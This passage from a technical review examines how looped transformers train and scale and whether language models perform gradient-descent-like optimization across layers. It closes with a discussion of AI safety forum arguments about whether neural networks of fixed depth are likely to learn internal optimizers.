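Even with the input available at every loop, training can produce a loop that does nothing useful. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two large training runs before the third succeeded. In the first, each loop made the tokens' states more alike until they were identical. The second model learned early on not to use the state from the previous loop, so its predictions were as good after one loop as after 32. This corresponds to a factor of zero in the one-variable case, where the first loop reaches the fixed point and later loops change nothing. For the third run, the researchers normalized the vectors at more points in each layer and lowered the learning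 rate, the step size of training itself. The resulting model improved with more loops.

### Forcing the state to decay

Large states are another source of trouble. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the update in a looped language model as

h ← Ah + Be + R(h, e),

where h is the state, e is the prepared input, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything that attention and the feed-forward networks add. They then drop R, because the remaining linear part has exact conditions for stability.

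For a single entry of the state, the linear part is h ← ah + b·e. The one-variable gradient step has this form, with a = 1 − ηλ. If a is between −1 and 1, h settles at b·e/(1 − a). If a = 1, every loop adds b·e, so h moves away from its starting value in proportion to the number of loops. If a is greater than 1, h grows exponentially.

Earlier looped models had no protection against drift or growth in this part of the update. Some simply add the input to the state, which makes a equal to 1. Others combine the two through a learned matrix, as Geiping and colleagues do, and nothing stops training from making A too large. Parcae, the design that Prairie and colleagues propose, uses a diagonal matrix with entries of the form

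a = exp(−Δ · exp(α)),

where training chooses α and the positive step size Δ. Each entry then lies between 0 and 1 for any value of α, so part of the old state decays in every loop.

The researchers compared the designs at five learning rates. Without extra normalization, the earlier design trained successfully only at the lowest rate, 0.0002. With normalization, it also trained successfully at 0.0004. Parcae did so at all five rates, up to 0.001. The runs that failed had learned an A with a factor of 1 or more. In a separate test, a looped model with 140 million parameters diverged until the researchers constrained A, which is good evidence that A caused the problem.

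The constraint still doesn't guarantee that the whole loop converges. In one variable, the loop shrinks small differences only if a plus the slope of R is between −1 and 1, but Parcae limits only a. Even with the constraint, large runs showed sudden jumps in the loss late in training, after about 170,000 updates. The researchers also had to normalize the prepared input to prevent these jumps.

### Training through only the last loops

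Training adjusts the shared weights by working backward from the final prediction through the loops, and it needs more memory for each additional loop it covers. Geiping and colleagues therefore go back through only the last eight loops, even if 50 have run. The layers that prepare the input still learn from every training example, because their output enters each of those eight loops.

How much this leaves out depends on whether the loop converges. In the one-variable example with a factor of 0.8, a change to w keeps only 17% of its effect after eight loops, so ignoring the earlier loops leaves out little. With a factor of −1.2, the effect grows to more than four times its original size. Training would also give a block no direct credit for early computations that only become useful much later, which may favor simple rules that improve any state they receive.

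Effects that grow with each loop may explain a problem that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. The researchers suspected that passing gradients through so many loops amplified small disturbances, and they cut the number of loops to four for the rest of training. They also increased the tokens per update and reduced the weight of one term in the loss, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of fewer loops. Still, it suggests that training difficulties can limit the loop count before inference begins.

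### Varying the loop count in training

If a model always runs the same number of loops in training, it isn't trained to give good answers at other counts. Geiping and colleagues drew the count at random, with a mean of 32. Most draws were below the mean, but a few were much higher, so training included some runs of around 40 or 50 loops.

They used one loop count for each small batch of text. Prairie and colleagues let the count vary between texts in the same batch, which reduced jumps in the loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token) during training. In their 140-million-parameter model with a mean of eight loops, this lowered the loss after a single loop from 8.99 to 3.38. The loss after eight loops barely changed, rising from 2.97 to 2.98.

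The choice of loop counts used in training matters too. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained the same small model on three schedules and tested each version at up to eight loops. The model has six distinct layers and 68 million parameters, and it runs each layer several times before moving on to the next. The losses below are averages over two training runs per schedule.

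| Loops in testing | Always 2 in training | 1 to 6 in training | 2 to 4 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.956 | 3.001 | 4.602 |
| 2 | 2.919 | 2.932 | 2.927 |
| 3 | 3.011 | 2.918 | 2.909 |
| 4 | 3.140 | 2.916 | 2.911 |
| 6 | 3.749 | 2.921 | 2.926 |
| 8 | not tested | 2.932 | 2.947 |

The model trained with exactly two loops works properly only with two. At six loops, its loss is 0.83 higher, so the typical probability it assigns to the right token has fallen by more than half. Both models trained with varying loop counts can run for eight loops, more than either had in training, with only a small drop in quality, but neither improves after four.

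Each repeated pass has learned scaling factors, called gates, that set how strongly it contributes, from almost nothing when a gate is near 0 to the full strength of an ordinary layer when it is near 1. When training sometimes used only one loop, the gates fell to between about 0.1 and 0.5. Kolokolov's explanation is that a model that may have to answer after one pass learns to do most of the computation in that pass, leaving only small corrections for the others. When training always used at least two loops, the gates in the later layers averaged between 0.6 and 0.9.

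Kolokolov concludes that the smallest count in the schedule is decisive. This is plausible, but the two schedules also differ in their largest count. An experiment with counts from two to six would separate the two effects, but Kolokolov leaves it to future work. The best losses also differ by only 0.007, although this is more than the variation between repeated runs.

### A state that settles while predictions get worse

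The model trained with exactly two loops fails much like the example that converges to 4 instead of 3. Each layer normalizes its input before using it, so it responds to the direction of a token's vector, not its length. In Kolokolov's measurements, the direction changed less with every extra pass and had almost settled by the sixth. Over the same passes, the loss in the run he measured rose from 2.92 to 4.06. The state was settling in a direction that the output layer had never been trained on.

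This makes it hard to decide when to stop. A rule that ends the loop once the whole vector stops changing would never stop this model, because the vector keeps growing by about 9% per pass. A rule based only on the vector's direction would end the loop after four or five passes, although the predictions were best after two. Kolokolov therefore recommends monitoring the predictions or training with varying numbers of passes, so that the loss is stable when the state settles.

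Geiping and colleagues tested a rule that makes their model stop looping on a token when the predicted probabilities hardly change from one loop to the next. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the model scored 5.56 out of 10 with this rule and 5.63 without it. It needed about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the number of loops before its predictions settle depends on the input.

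The Ouro models learn when to stop looping. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold chosen by the user. In the last stage of training, the gate learns to continue when another loop lowers the loss on the current token by more than about 0.005. The rule depends only on the next loop's improvement, so it would miss a loop that doesn't lower the loss enough itself but makes the following loop useful.

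Geiping and colleagues ran their model for up to 128 loops and tracked the states of selected tokens. Many settled at a fixed point, some moved in orbits, and some drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. The orbits don't fit plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, which can overshoot a minimum from side to side but doesn't circle it. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model might use the drifting tokens to count loops, but this is a guess based on a few examples.

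### Where the gains stop

The model of Geiping and colleagues provides the most detailed data on how much each loop helps a large model. With 32 loops, it performs 132 layer applications using eight distinct layers. These are its scores, in percent, on three multiple-choice tests: SciQ and ARC-Easy, on science, and MMLU, on many academic subjects.

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
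| 4 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy rises by about 2.2 percentage points per loop between the fourth and eighth loops, 0.3 points per loop between the eighth and sixteenth, and 0.09 points per loop after that. Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling facts, stops improving by 16 loops. Accuracy on MMLU improves later, but guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned little that this test could measure.

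Harder problems benefit from more loops. The model solves GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by writing out its reasoning. It scored zero with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. More loops were also useful when the input included examples. On a harder set of science questions, performance leveled off after 8 to 12 loops without examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50. This fits the idea that extra loops help when there is more to work out from the input.

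The researchers also trained a version that passes through the shared block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored about 2% on GSM8K, compared with 9% to 10% for the looped model. The looped model applied more than 16 times as many layers to each token, so the comparison shows that extra computation helped, but not that looping is the best way to use it.

Prairie and colleagues tested this more systematically. They trained models with 140 million, 370 million, 770 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all with a mean of eight loops, and tested them with up to 16. At every size, the gains leveled off near eight loops. In the 140-million-parameter model used for the stability tests, loss fell from 3.28 with one loop to 2.97 with four, but only to 2.95 with eight.

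They then trained models of the two smaller sizes with means of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 loops and tested them at up to 24. A single formula described the results well:

loss after T loops = F + Z · exp(−zT/μ),

where μ is the mean loop count in training, F is the lowest loss the model can reach by looping, and Z and z are constants fitted to the data. F depends on μ and on the amount of training data, but not on T. Each extra loop multiplies the remaining gap to F by exp(−z/μ), much as a convergent gradient step multiplies the error by a constant.

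Training with more loops lowers F but also makes each loop improve the model less. At T = μ, the remaining gap is Z · exp(−z) for every model, so a model trained with a mean of 12 loops needs 12 loops to get as close to its limit as a model trained with a mean of four gets in four loops. Prairie and colleagues mention this slower progress as a drawback. They also contrast their results with earlier studies of small artificial tasks, where looped models kept improving when run for more loops than they were trained with.

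The useful number of loops can still grow if training uses more compute. When Prairie and colleagues kept the model at 140 million parameters and divided the training compute between loops and data, the best mean number of loops rose from 2 to 10 as the compute budget grew 64-fold. In their fitted trend, the best number of loops grows about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of language tests, models without loops scored slightly better at the smallest budgets, but looped models scored better at the largest. These comparisons don't include using the extra compute to train a larger model.

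The Ouro results show less clearly how much each loop helps, because the main comparisons are with other companies' models. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model performs about as well as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. It uses much less memory but no less computation, since running its 24 layers four times takes roughly as much work as running an ordinary model with more than 5 billion parameters. Differences in training data may also explain part of the result.

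Zhu and colleagues do report one gain beyond the four loops used in training. On a test of responses to harmful requests, the Ouro models became safer as the number of loops increased, even past four. This is weak evidence that optimization continued, because refusing harmful requests is quite different from solving harder problems.

### Repeated layers against distinct layers

How much looping eases the limit on depth depends on how much a repeated layer helps compared with a new one. In Kolokolov's experiments, running a three-layer model's layers twice lowered the loss from 3.112 to 3.055, while an ordinary six-layer model reached 2.951. Looping therefore achieved 35% of the gain from doubling the number of distinct layers. Running six layers twice achieved 24% of the gain from moving to 12 distinct layers. In both cases, the ordinary model used about as much computation as the looped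 one, and its loss was about 0.10 lower.

Looping helped when the number of parameters was fixed, but had no advantage when only the amount of computation was fixed. The ordinary models in the fixed-computation comparison also had twice as many parameters in their layers, so their advantage may come from storing more knowledge as well as from having different layers. All these models were small, with 46 to 110 million parameters, and were trained on only 2 billion tokens.

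A scaling law by Schwethelm and colleagues for ordinary models with up to 1.6 billion parameters also shows diminishing returns. Under this law, a block that runs r times is worth r^0.46 distinct blocks. Two loops are worth 1.38 blocks and four are worth 1.89, so the third and fourth loops together add only about half a block. These values measure the effect of looping on the loss, not the number of steps of any algorithm.

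*SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other organizations, found a way to make looping improve models without increasing compute. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer has many alternative feed-forward networks and each token uses only a few. To offset the computation added by the extra loops, the researchers shortened the token vectors. They then added more alternative networks to restore the total number of parameters, which adds little computation because most of those networks stay inactive. They also kept the memory needed for earlier tokens nearly the same.

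Researchers looped the middle six layers of models with 12 distinct layers and about 200 million active parameters, training a separate model for each loop count.

| Passes through the middle layers | Layer applications | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.9445 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9257 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9385 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.9360 |

Two passes gave the lowest loss. Three and four passes still beat the model without loops, but to offset the extra computation, the researchers had to shorten the vectors so much that part of the benefit was lost. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small difference between three and four passes means little. *SMELT* cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who found that two loops worked best in mixture-of-experts models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

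The advantage of two passes persisted in larger models, with up to 54 billion parameters outside the token embeddings. Looped models reached the same loss with 7% to 10% less training compute at a budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and with 15% to 18% less at 10²¹. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the true reduction at the smaller budget could be as low as 1%. Every model ran with the loop count it had in training, so these results, unlike those of Kolokolov and of Prairie and colleagues, don't show what happens when a trained model runs longer.

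Two loops also give a model little time to settle at a fixed point. Steps toward a fixed point normally shrink, but in the *SMELT* models the second pass changed the token vectors more than the first did, in much the same direction. The second pass therefore seems to build on the first instead of making a small final correction.

Average loss may miss some of the benefit of extra loops, because many tokens are easy to predict without them. *SMELT* cites work by Saunshi and colleagues in which looped models had a higher loss than ordinary models with the same compute, but gained disproportionately on reasoning tasks. Kolokolov, who measured only the loss, notes that the larger gains in other studies come from tasks where one more pass can correct a wrong answer.

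## Do language models optimize layer by layer?

Small transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can learn to optimize layer by layer, much like the regression networks in earlier sections. The evidence that language models trained on text do the same is weak. The best-known study that claims to find gradient descent in them relies partly on a similarity score, but untrained models score about as well as trained ones. In the language model Llama 3.1, the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token, and the model doesn't use more layers for harder problems.

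### Sequence models that build their own dataset

The regression networks trained only on lists of labeled examples, whereas language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved a step closer to this by training transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest version, leaving out noise, each sequence follows the rule

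s_{t+1} = W s_t,

where W is a random matrix that changes a vector's direction but not its length. Every sequence has a new W, so the network can't store the rule in its weights.

Nobody tells the network which vectors are inputs and which are labels, but the sequence supplies its own examples. Suppose W turns a vector by 90 degrees and the sequence starts with (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). The network can treat (2, 1) → (−1, 2) and (−1, 2) → (−2, −1) as two examples and fit a matrix Φ to them by lowering the loss

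L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖².

One gradient step from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.2 predicts

0.2 × [−5 × (−1, 2) + 0 × (−2, −1)] = (1, −2),

where −5 and 0 are the dot products of the two example inputs with the current vector. The prediction is exactly right. One step is enough because the curvature is 5 in every direction, which is rarely true of random sequences.

In a workshop abstract with the same title, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues call this process mesa-optimization and divide it into two parts. The network first constructs a learning objective, then solves it by optimization. Linear probes showed the first part in the first layer, which copies about as much history as the task requires. From that layer's output at position 50, a probe recovered the vector at position 49 almost perfectly but did much worse on older ones. In a harder version of the task, where the network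 receives only part of each vector and needs several past items to infer the rest, the probe could recover positions 46 to 49.

### One step per layer, but of a different algorithm

When the tokens already held pairs of neighboring vectors, a single layer of linear attention learned to take one gradient step almost exactly. Repeating this step in deeper networks works less well, because each position can use only the items before it. After the first layer, the errors at different positions come from fits to different amounts of data, and the next layer would mix these errors.

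Von Oswald and colleagues describe an algorithm that avoids this problem. Let M be the sum of s_i s_iᵀ over the example inputs, plus a small penalty term. The layers leave the examples unchanged and gradually turn the current vector s_t into M⁻¹s_t. A final gradient step from zero then gives

Σ s_{i+1} (s_i · M⁻¹s_t),

which is the least-squares prediction. Each layer performs one step of an iterative method for solving Mx = s_t. The faster version of this method uses Chebyshev iteration, which belongs to the same family as the accelerated method in an earlier section. Most of the layers therefore improve the preconditioning, and only the last step fits Φ.

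If trained networks work this way, both the next vector and M⁻¹s_t should become easier to read out in later layers. Researchers found this pattern when they probed six-layer networks with linear attention and standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. The result for M⁻¹s_t is more informative because it is an intermediate quantity that few other methods would need, while any network that predicts well will have the next vector in its late layers. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

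Other tests support the same account:

- Transformers with three and seven attention layers had almost the same error, at every sequence length, as three and seven steps of the algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's constants for accuracy, not to imitate the networks.
- The researchers replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. With large enough vectors, this barely changed the loss from the second layer on. It failed in the first layer, where copying a particular token requires the softmax.
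- They designed a "mesa-layer" that solves the least-squares problem exactly in one layer. One ordinary attention layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed all the seven-layer transformers.

The replacement test is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what followed it. That method needs the softmax to pick out a single item, and it becomes much less accurate as the vectors get longer.

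Some of the best evidence comes from a characteristic mistake the trained networks made on ordinary regression tasks, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. The first layer pairs every vector with its neighbor, so it also treats each yᵢ as an input with the label xᵢ₊₁. With n examples, n − 1 of the 2n − 1 pairs are false. The networks' error rose briefly before it fell, as did the error of exact least squares on the same overlapping pairs. The researchers largely corrected the problem by training a separator token to place between examples.

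These results all concern vectors of real numbers that follow simple rules, for which least squares is close to ideal. Von Oswald and colleagues call their result a toy model of mesa-optimization and say other settings need more work. The workshop abstract suggests only that the same process might underlie in-context learning in large language models.

### In-context learning as implicit finetuning

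In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that examples in a prompt affect a model trained on text in much the same way as finetuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In their account, attention applies the update temporarily, without changing the stored weights.

Their argument leaves out the softmax and splits an attention layer's output for a query vector q into two parts:

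W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

The matrix Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ sums over the tokens of the examples, and W₀ contains the effect of the other tokens. The examples act like an update that adds this matrix to W₀. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of outer products, with error signals in place of the values vᵢ.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to every linear attention layer, whatever its weights. In the regression construction, the values contain the current errors on a known loss, whereas Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" without showing that they are the gradient of any particular loss. Even if their account were right, it would not support counting layers as optimization steps, because each layer updates its own matrices. More layers would mean more matrices to update, not more steps on the same problem.

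They tested the claim on GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text classification tasks, using up to 32 examples. For comparison, they finetuned only the key and value matrices, in a single pass over the same examples. Of the test cases that finetuning corrected, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The changes that the two methods made to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 and 0.23 in the two models, compared with about zero for random changes.

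The overlap in correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems. On SST2, a test of whether movie reviews are positive or negative, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 70.5% without examples to 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The examples must therefore have corrected at least three quarters of its mistakes, so a large overlap with almost any other method was likely. The accuracies also differ widely for two processes that supposedly do much the same thing. Finetuning reached only 73.9% on SST2. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller model scored 55% without examples, 64% after finetuning and 76% with examples.

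### Untrained models as a control

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison and added a control that Dai and colleagues had left out, an untrained transformer. Such a model cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows to finetuning must come from the architecture or the measurement. One version had entirely random weights, and the other kept only the trained token embeddings and normalization. The table gives average cosine similarities over five of the tasks, using the paper's corrected measures.

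| Model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The attention outputs, which affect the prediction more directly, are no more similar to finetuning in the trained model than in the untrained one. The result for the attention weights is less clear. The trained model has the highest average, but much of its lead comes from a single task, and the untrained model scores slightly higher on two of the five tasks.

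The corrections were necessary because Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length one before measuring how it changed. Suppose z is the output without examples, and both methods add random, unrelated vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as z. Then z + r and z + r′ are both twice as long as z. After scaling, the changes point in the directions r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, which alone gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4. Removing the scaling lowered the average similarity for finetuning from 0.19 to 0.10 across all six tasks.

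Deutch and colleagues also point out that what a layer adds during a forward pass depends only on the layers before it. In finetuning, however, the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the error travels backward from the output.

They therefore tried a version of finetuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. This raised the similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of the attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34. Even so, a similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, close to a right angle. This version also makes larger updates, which the researchers could not rule out as the cause of the improvement.

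### Order, sparse weights and prior knowledge

Another objection is that gradient descent on all examples at once gives the same result in any order, while in-context learning does not. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) put eight examples into the prompt of LLaMa-7B in ten different orders and found that the predicted probabilities changed considerably. Deutch and colleagues reply that finetuning on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, would also depend on order. But Shen and colleagues tested two such methods and found in-context learning much more sensitive to order than either.

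This is good evidence against an exact match with those forms of finetuning, but weaker evidence against optimization in general. A language model can use earlier examples when processing later ones, but not the reverse. A stack of gradient-descent layers under this restriction would also depend on order, because the errors at each position would reflect only the examples before it.

Shen and colleagues also note that the regression construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMa's matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors would fill the construction's matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the layer computes. Their question about the step size is harder to answer. The construction divides by a number of examples fixed in its weights, but a language model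 has to handle prompts with any number of examples, including none.

Finetuning LLaMa-7B on eight examples gave an average accuracy of 42% on four classification tasks, and finetuning on 512 raised it to 70%. With only a few examples, in-context learning did about as well as finetuning on 512. These results suggest a different explanation of in-context learning, and Shen and colleagues propose that the examples may help the model recognize a task it already knows. Such a model would select an existing ability and may have no error to reduce step by step.

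Both critiques still allow a transformer to optimize a small model inside itself, which is what the regression and sequence studies found. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by finetuning only the value matrix of a middle or deep layer, and again found a mismatch. But the small model could be in other weights, and they could not search every possible set. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

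### What successive layers do in large models

Comparing a model with finetuning tests only one idea about its layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, directly measured what each layer contributes, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem twice, skipping one layer the second time, and measured how much the additions made by later layers changed.

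Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on later layers, although the final prediction still depended on these second-half layers. Skipping second-half layers only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers near the output. The second half therefore seems to improve the prediction for the current token without producing intermediate results that later tokens use.

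The researchers also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate vectors, a method called the logit lens. From about the middle of the network, the resulting predictions moved quickly toward the model's final prediction. Although this resembles an iterative algorithm approaching its solution, it doesn't show that the layers reduce an error. The distance to the final prediction has to be zero at the last layer, even if that prediction is wrong.

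The layer-skipping results also fit poorly with the idea that each layer corrects the error left by earlier ones. In gradient descent, every step depends on that remaining error. If each step multiplies the error by 0.8, skipping one makes every later step 25% larger. Layers in the second half of the network depend much less on each other than those in the first half do, which suggests separate adjustments more than a sequence of corrections. A very slow algorithm could also show weak dependence between layers, because at a factor of 0.99 the later steps would grow by only 1%, but it would achieve little in a few dozen layers.

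Csordás and colleagues found that the model did not rely on deeper layers for harder problems. They calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered for later tokens, and it hardly changed with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Although a fixed stack runs all its layers on every problem, an iterative algorithm would finish most of an easy problem early, so its later layers would matter more on hard problems.

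The researchers erased the information in one token at a time, at each layer of a smaller Llama model. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had done one operation per layer, the numbers needed for later operations should have mattered until later layers.

The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, as the theory of transformers trained on tree-structured data also predicted. If so, doubling the number of layers can make each layer's change smaller without doubling the number of steps. Still, across 132 language models, deeper ones generally performed better, even after the researchers accounted for other measures of size.

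*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It finds unused depth across model sizes, training methods and task difficulties, but notes that measures of effective depth need better validation. In an exploratory test, Csordás and colleagues found signs that MoEUT, which reuses layers, may use its depth more efficiently than ordinary transformers.

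### How any loop becomes a gradient step

The first section noted that Huang and colleagues can write any basic loop as a gradient step by using the block's own output as the target. In symbols, the block turns the state y into t = Block(y), and the local objective is −y·t. With t held constant, the gradient is −t, so a step with size η and decay λ is

y ← (1 − ηλ)y + ηt.

Setting η = λ = 1 leaves only t, the output of the block.

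For example, a block might add 1 to a number y. When y is 3, the target is 4, so the local objective is −4y. On the next loop, y is 4 and the target is 5, so the objective is −5y. By this algebra, a simple counter is an optimizer whose objective changes at every step.

The 90-degree turn from the sequence example is a stronger counterexample. A loop that repeats this turn returns the state to its starting point after four passes. Any fixed loss would then return to its starting value, so it cannot fall on all four passes. The formula still describes each pass as a gradient step on that pass's own local objective.

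Huang and colleagues start from an optimizer and use it to design a loop, which they describe as the reverse of earlier work on in-context learning. They say that they hold the target fixed only for the derivation, and that the local objective differs from the language-modeling loss used in training. They don't claim that the models already optimize this objective.

### Training results for optimizer-based loops

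The framework can be tested as a design method. If a loop transforms the state before it enters the block, a true gradient step must apply the transpose of that transformation to the block's output before updating the state. Parcae and HyperLoop, two existing looped designs, don't follow this rule. When Huang and colleagues changed them to follow it, average accuracy on commonsense tests rose from 59.1% to 59.3% for Parcae and from 58.9% to 59.5% for HyperLoop.

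They then designed a new loop, OperLoop, using the objective ½‖o − t‖², where o is the transformed state that enters the block. Its update depends on the difference between the block's output and input. The model also sets a step size for each loop, which can only decrease from one loop to the next. The researchers compared OperLoop with ordinary models of 5 and 10 billion parameters. The looped models had about half as many parameters, ran their middle layers three times, and used the same training compute. The table gives average scores in percent.

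| Tests and model size | Ordinary | Parcae | HyperLoop | OperLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, smaller | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Math, code and reasoning, smaller | 23.9 | 24.1 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| Commonsense, larger | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Math, code and reasoning, larger | 36.4 | 36.3 | 36.6 | 37.5 |

OperLoop had the best average among the looped models in every row, and it beat the ordinary models on math, code and reasoning. Some of the differences are small. On the HumanEval programming test, for instance, the smaller OperLoop model solved three more of the 164 problems than the ordinary one.

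Removing the new objective lowered the smaller model's average on math, code and reasoning from 25.6% to 24.8%, and fixing the step size at 1 lowered it to 24.4%. A separately trained version with six loops reached 31.9% but used two thirds more compute than the ordinary model.

These results support the framework as a source of design ideas, but they don't show that the state moves toward a solution of the problem in the prompt. A more stable update could produce the same gains. The new objective still takes its target from the block, and it reaches zero at any fixed point, where the block returns its input unchanged. As the previous section showed, a loop can settle at a fixed point that gives the wrong answer.

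### What would count as evidence

To test whether a language model optimizes layer by layer, researchers mainly need an objective that they can state without looking at the output of the layer they want to explain, and that stays the same across layers or loops. Squared error on the examples meets both conditions in the regression and sequence tasks. For a language model, a candidate might be the error of a small internal classifier on the examples in the prompt, but researchers would need to find this classifier in the model's states before they could measure its error.

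If a language model optimizes layer by layer, its error should fall with depth at the rate of a specific algorithm, and more slowly on problems where that algorithm needs more steps. A decline alone is weak evidence, because the layers of any well-trained network contribute to its answer. Comparing the model with untrained ones, as Deutch and colleagues did, would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

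Interventions on the state could provide the strongest evidence. Suppose a network runs gradient descent on the first section's two-example problem, where the curvatures are 18 and 2, with a step size of 0.05. If researchers disturb its estimate of w₁, each step should multiply the disturbance by 0.1, leaving almost nothing after five steps. If they disturb w₂ instead, each step should multiply the disturbance by 0.9, leaving 59% after five steps. Halving the input of the second example, from (0, 2) to (0, 1), lowers the curvature along w₂ to 0.5, so 88% of the w₂ disturbance should remain after five steps.

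Many loops recover from disturbances simply because they converge, so recovery alone would not show that a loop is an optimizer. If the recovery rate differed by direction and changed with the examples in the prompt as expected from the algorithm, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

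## Does fixed depth make a learned internal optimizer less likely?

Fixed depth makes long internal searches harder to learn, because an ordinary network has to store each repetition of a step in a different layer. It is much less of an obstacle to short optimizations made of simple steps, which trained regression networks do learn. Looped models avoid the extra storage by reusing the same layers, so by the same reasoning they are more likely to learn internal optimizers. Most of this debate took place on AI safety forums and concerns search over plans and actions, whereas the experiments in earlier sections concern fitting a rule to examples.

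### The compactness argument

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. The argument about depth is mainly an objection to the one based on compactness.

1. Some tasks require very complex behavior.
2. Training tends to prefer simple models to complex ones that perform equally well.
3. An optimizer is a compact source of complex behavior, because it stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves.
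4. On such tasks, training will therefore tend to produce optimizers.

Their example is a network that has to output a path through a maze. For a large maze, a list of every turn is longer than a general method for finding paths. If the preference for short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single maze could produce a network that solves all mazes.

The third premise depends on repetition. A program can solve a maze by marking the starting square, then marking every open square next to a marked one until the marks reach the exit. The program is short because it contains this rule only once and repeats it in a loop. Suppose that storing a move takes 2 bits and storing the rule takes 1,000. The program then needs about 1,000 bits for a maze of any size, so it is shorter than a stored route of more than 500 moves.

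The second premise is harder to assess. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said that the chance of getting an optimizer depends on how simple optimizers are by the standards of the training process, which is hard to judge without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside a network.

Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that the preference for simplicity does not fade in large models, even though they have room for complicated solutions. His argument rests on double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Beyond that size, every model fits the training data perfectly, so the further improvement must come from which perfect fit training selects. Hubinger takes the selected fit to be a simpler one.

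In the comments, Rohin Shah doubted that double descent occurs in most realistic settings, and another reader noted that it disappears if training ends once performance on held-out data stops improving. Shah also expected powerful systems to be too small, relative to their data, to reach the second descent. He did not think this was evidence against mesa-optimizers, since human brains are also too small relative to their data and he regards humans as mesa-optimizers.

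### A separate copy for every step

The forum post *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* disputes the third premise. It agrees that optimizers are compact in most programming languages, which have an instruction for repeating a step. But it argues that an ordinary neural network needs separate weights for each round of an optimization loop, because it uses each weight only once per forward pass. A footnote exempts recurrent networks, which reuse weights.

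The post contrasts weights with genes, which last through an organism's life and can produce the same protein many times. A neuron that genes help to build can also fire repeatedly. A single mutation can therefore introduce a repeating process, which would help explain why evolution produced brains that learn and plan.

A transformer does reuse each layer's weights by applying them to every token, but it does so in parallel. No use of a layer receives the result of another use of the same layer, so this reuse doesn't let the network repeat a step on its own output.

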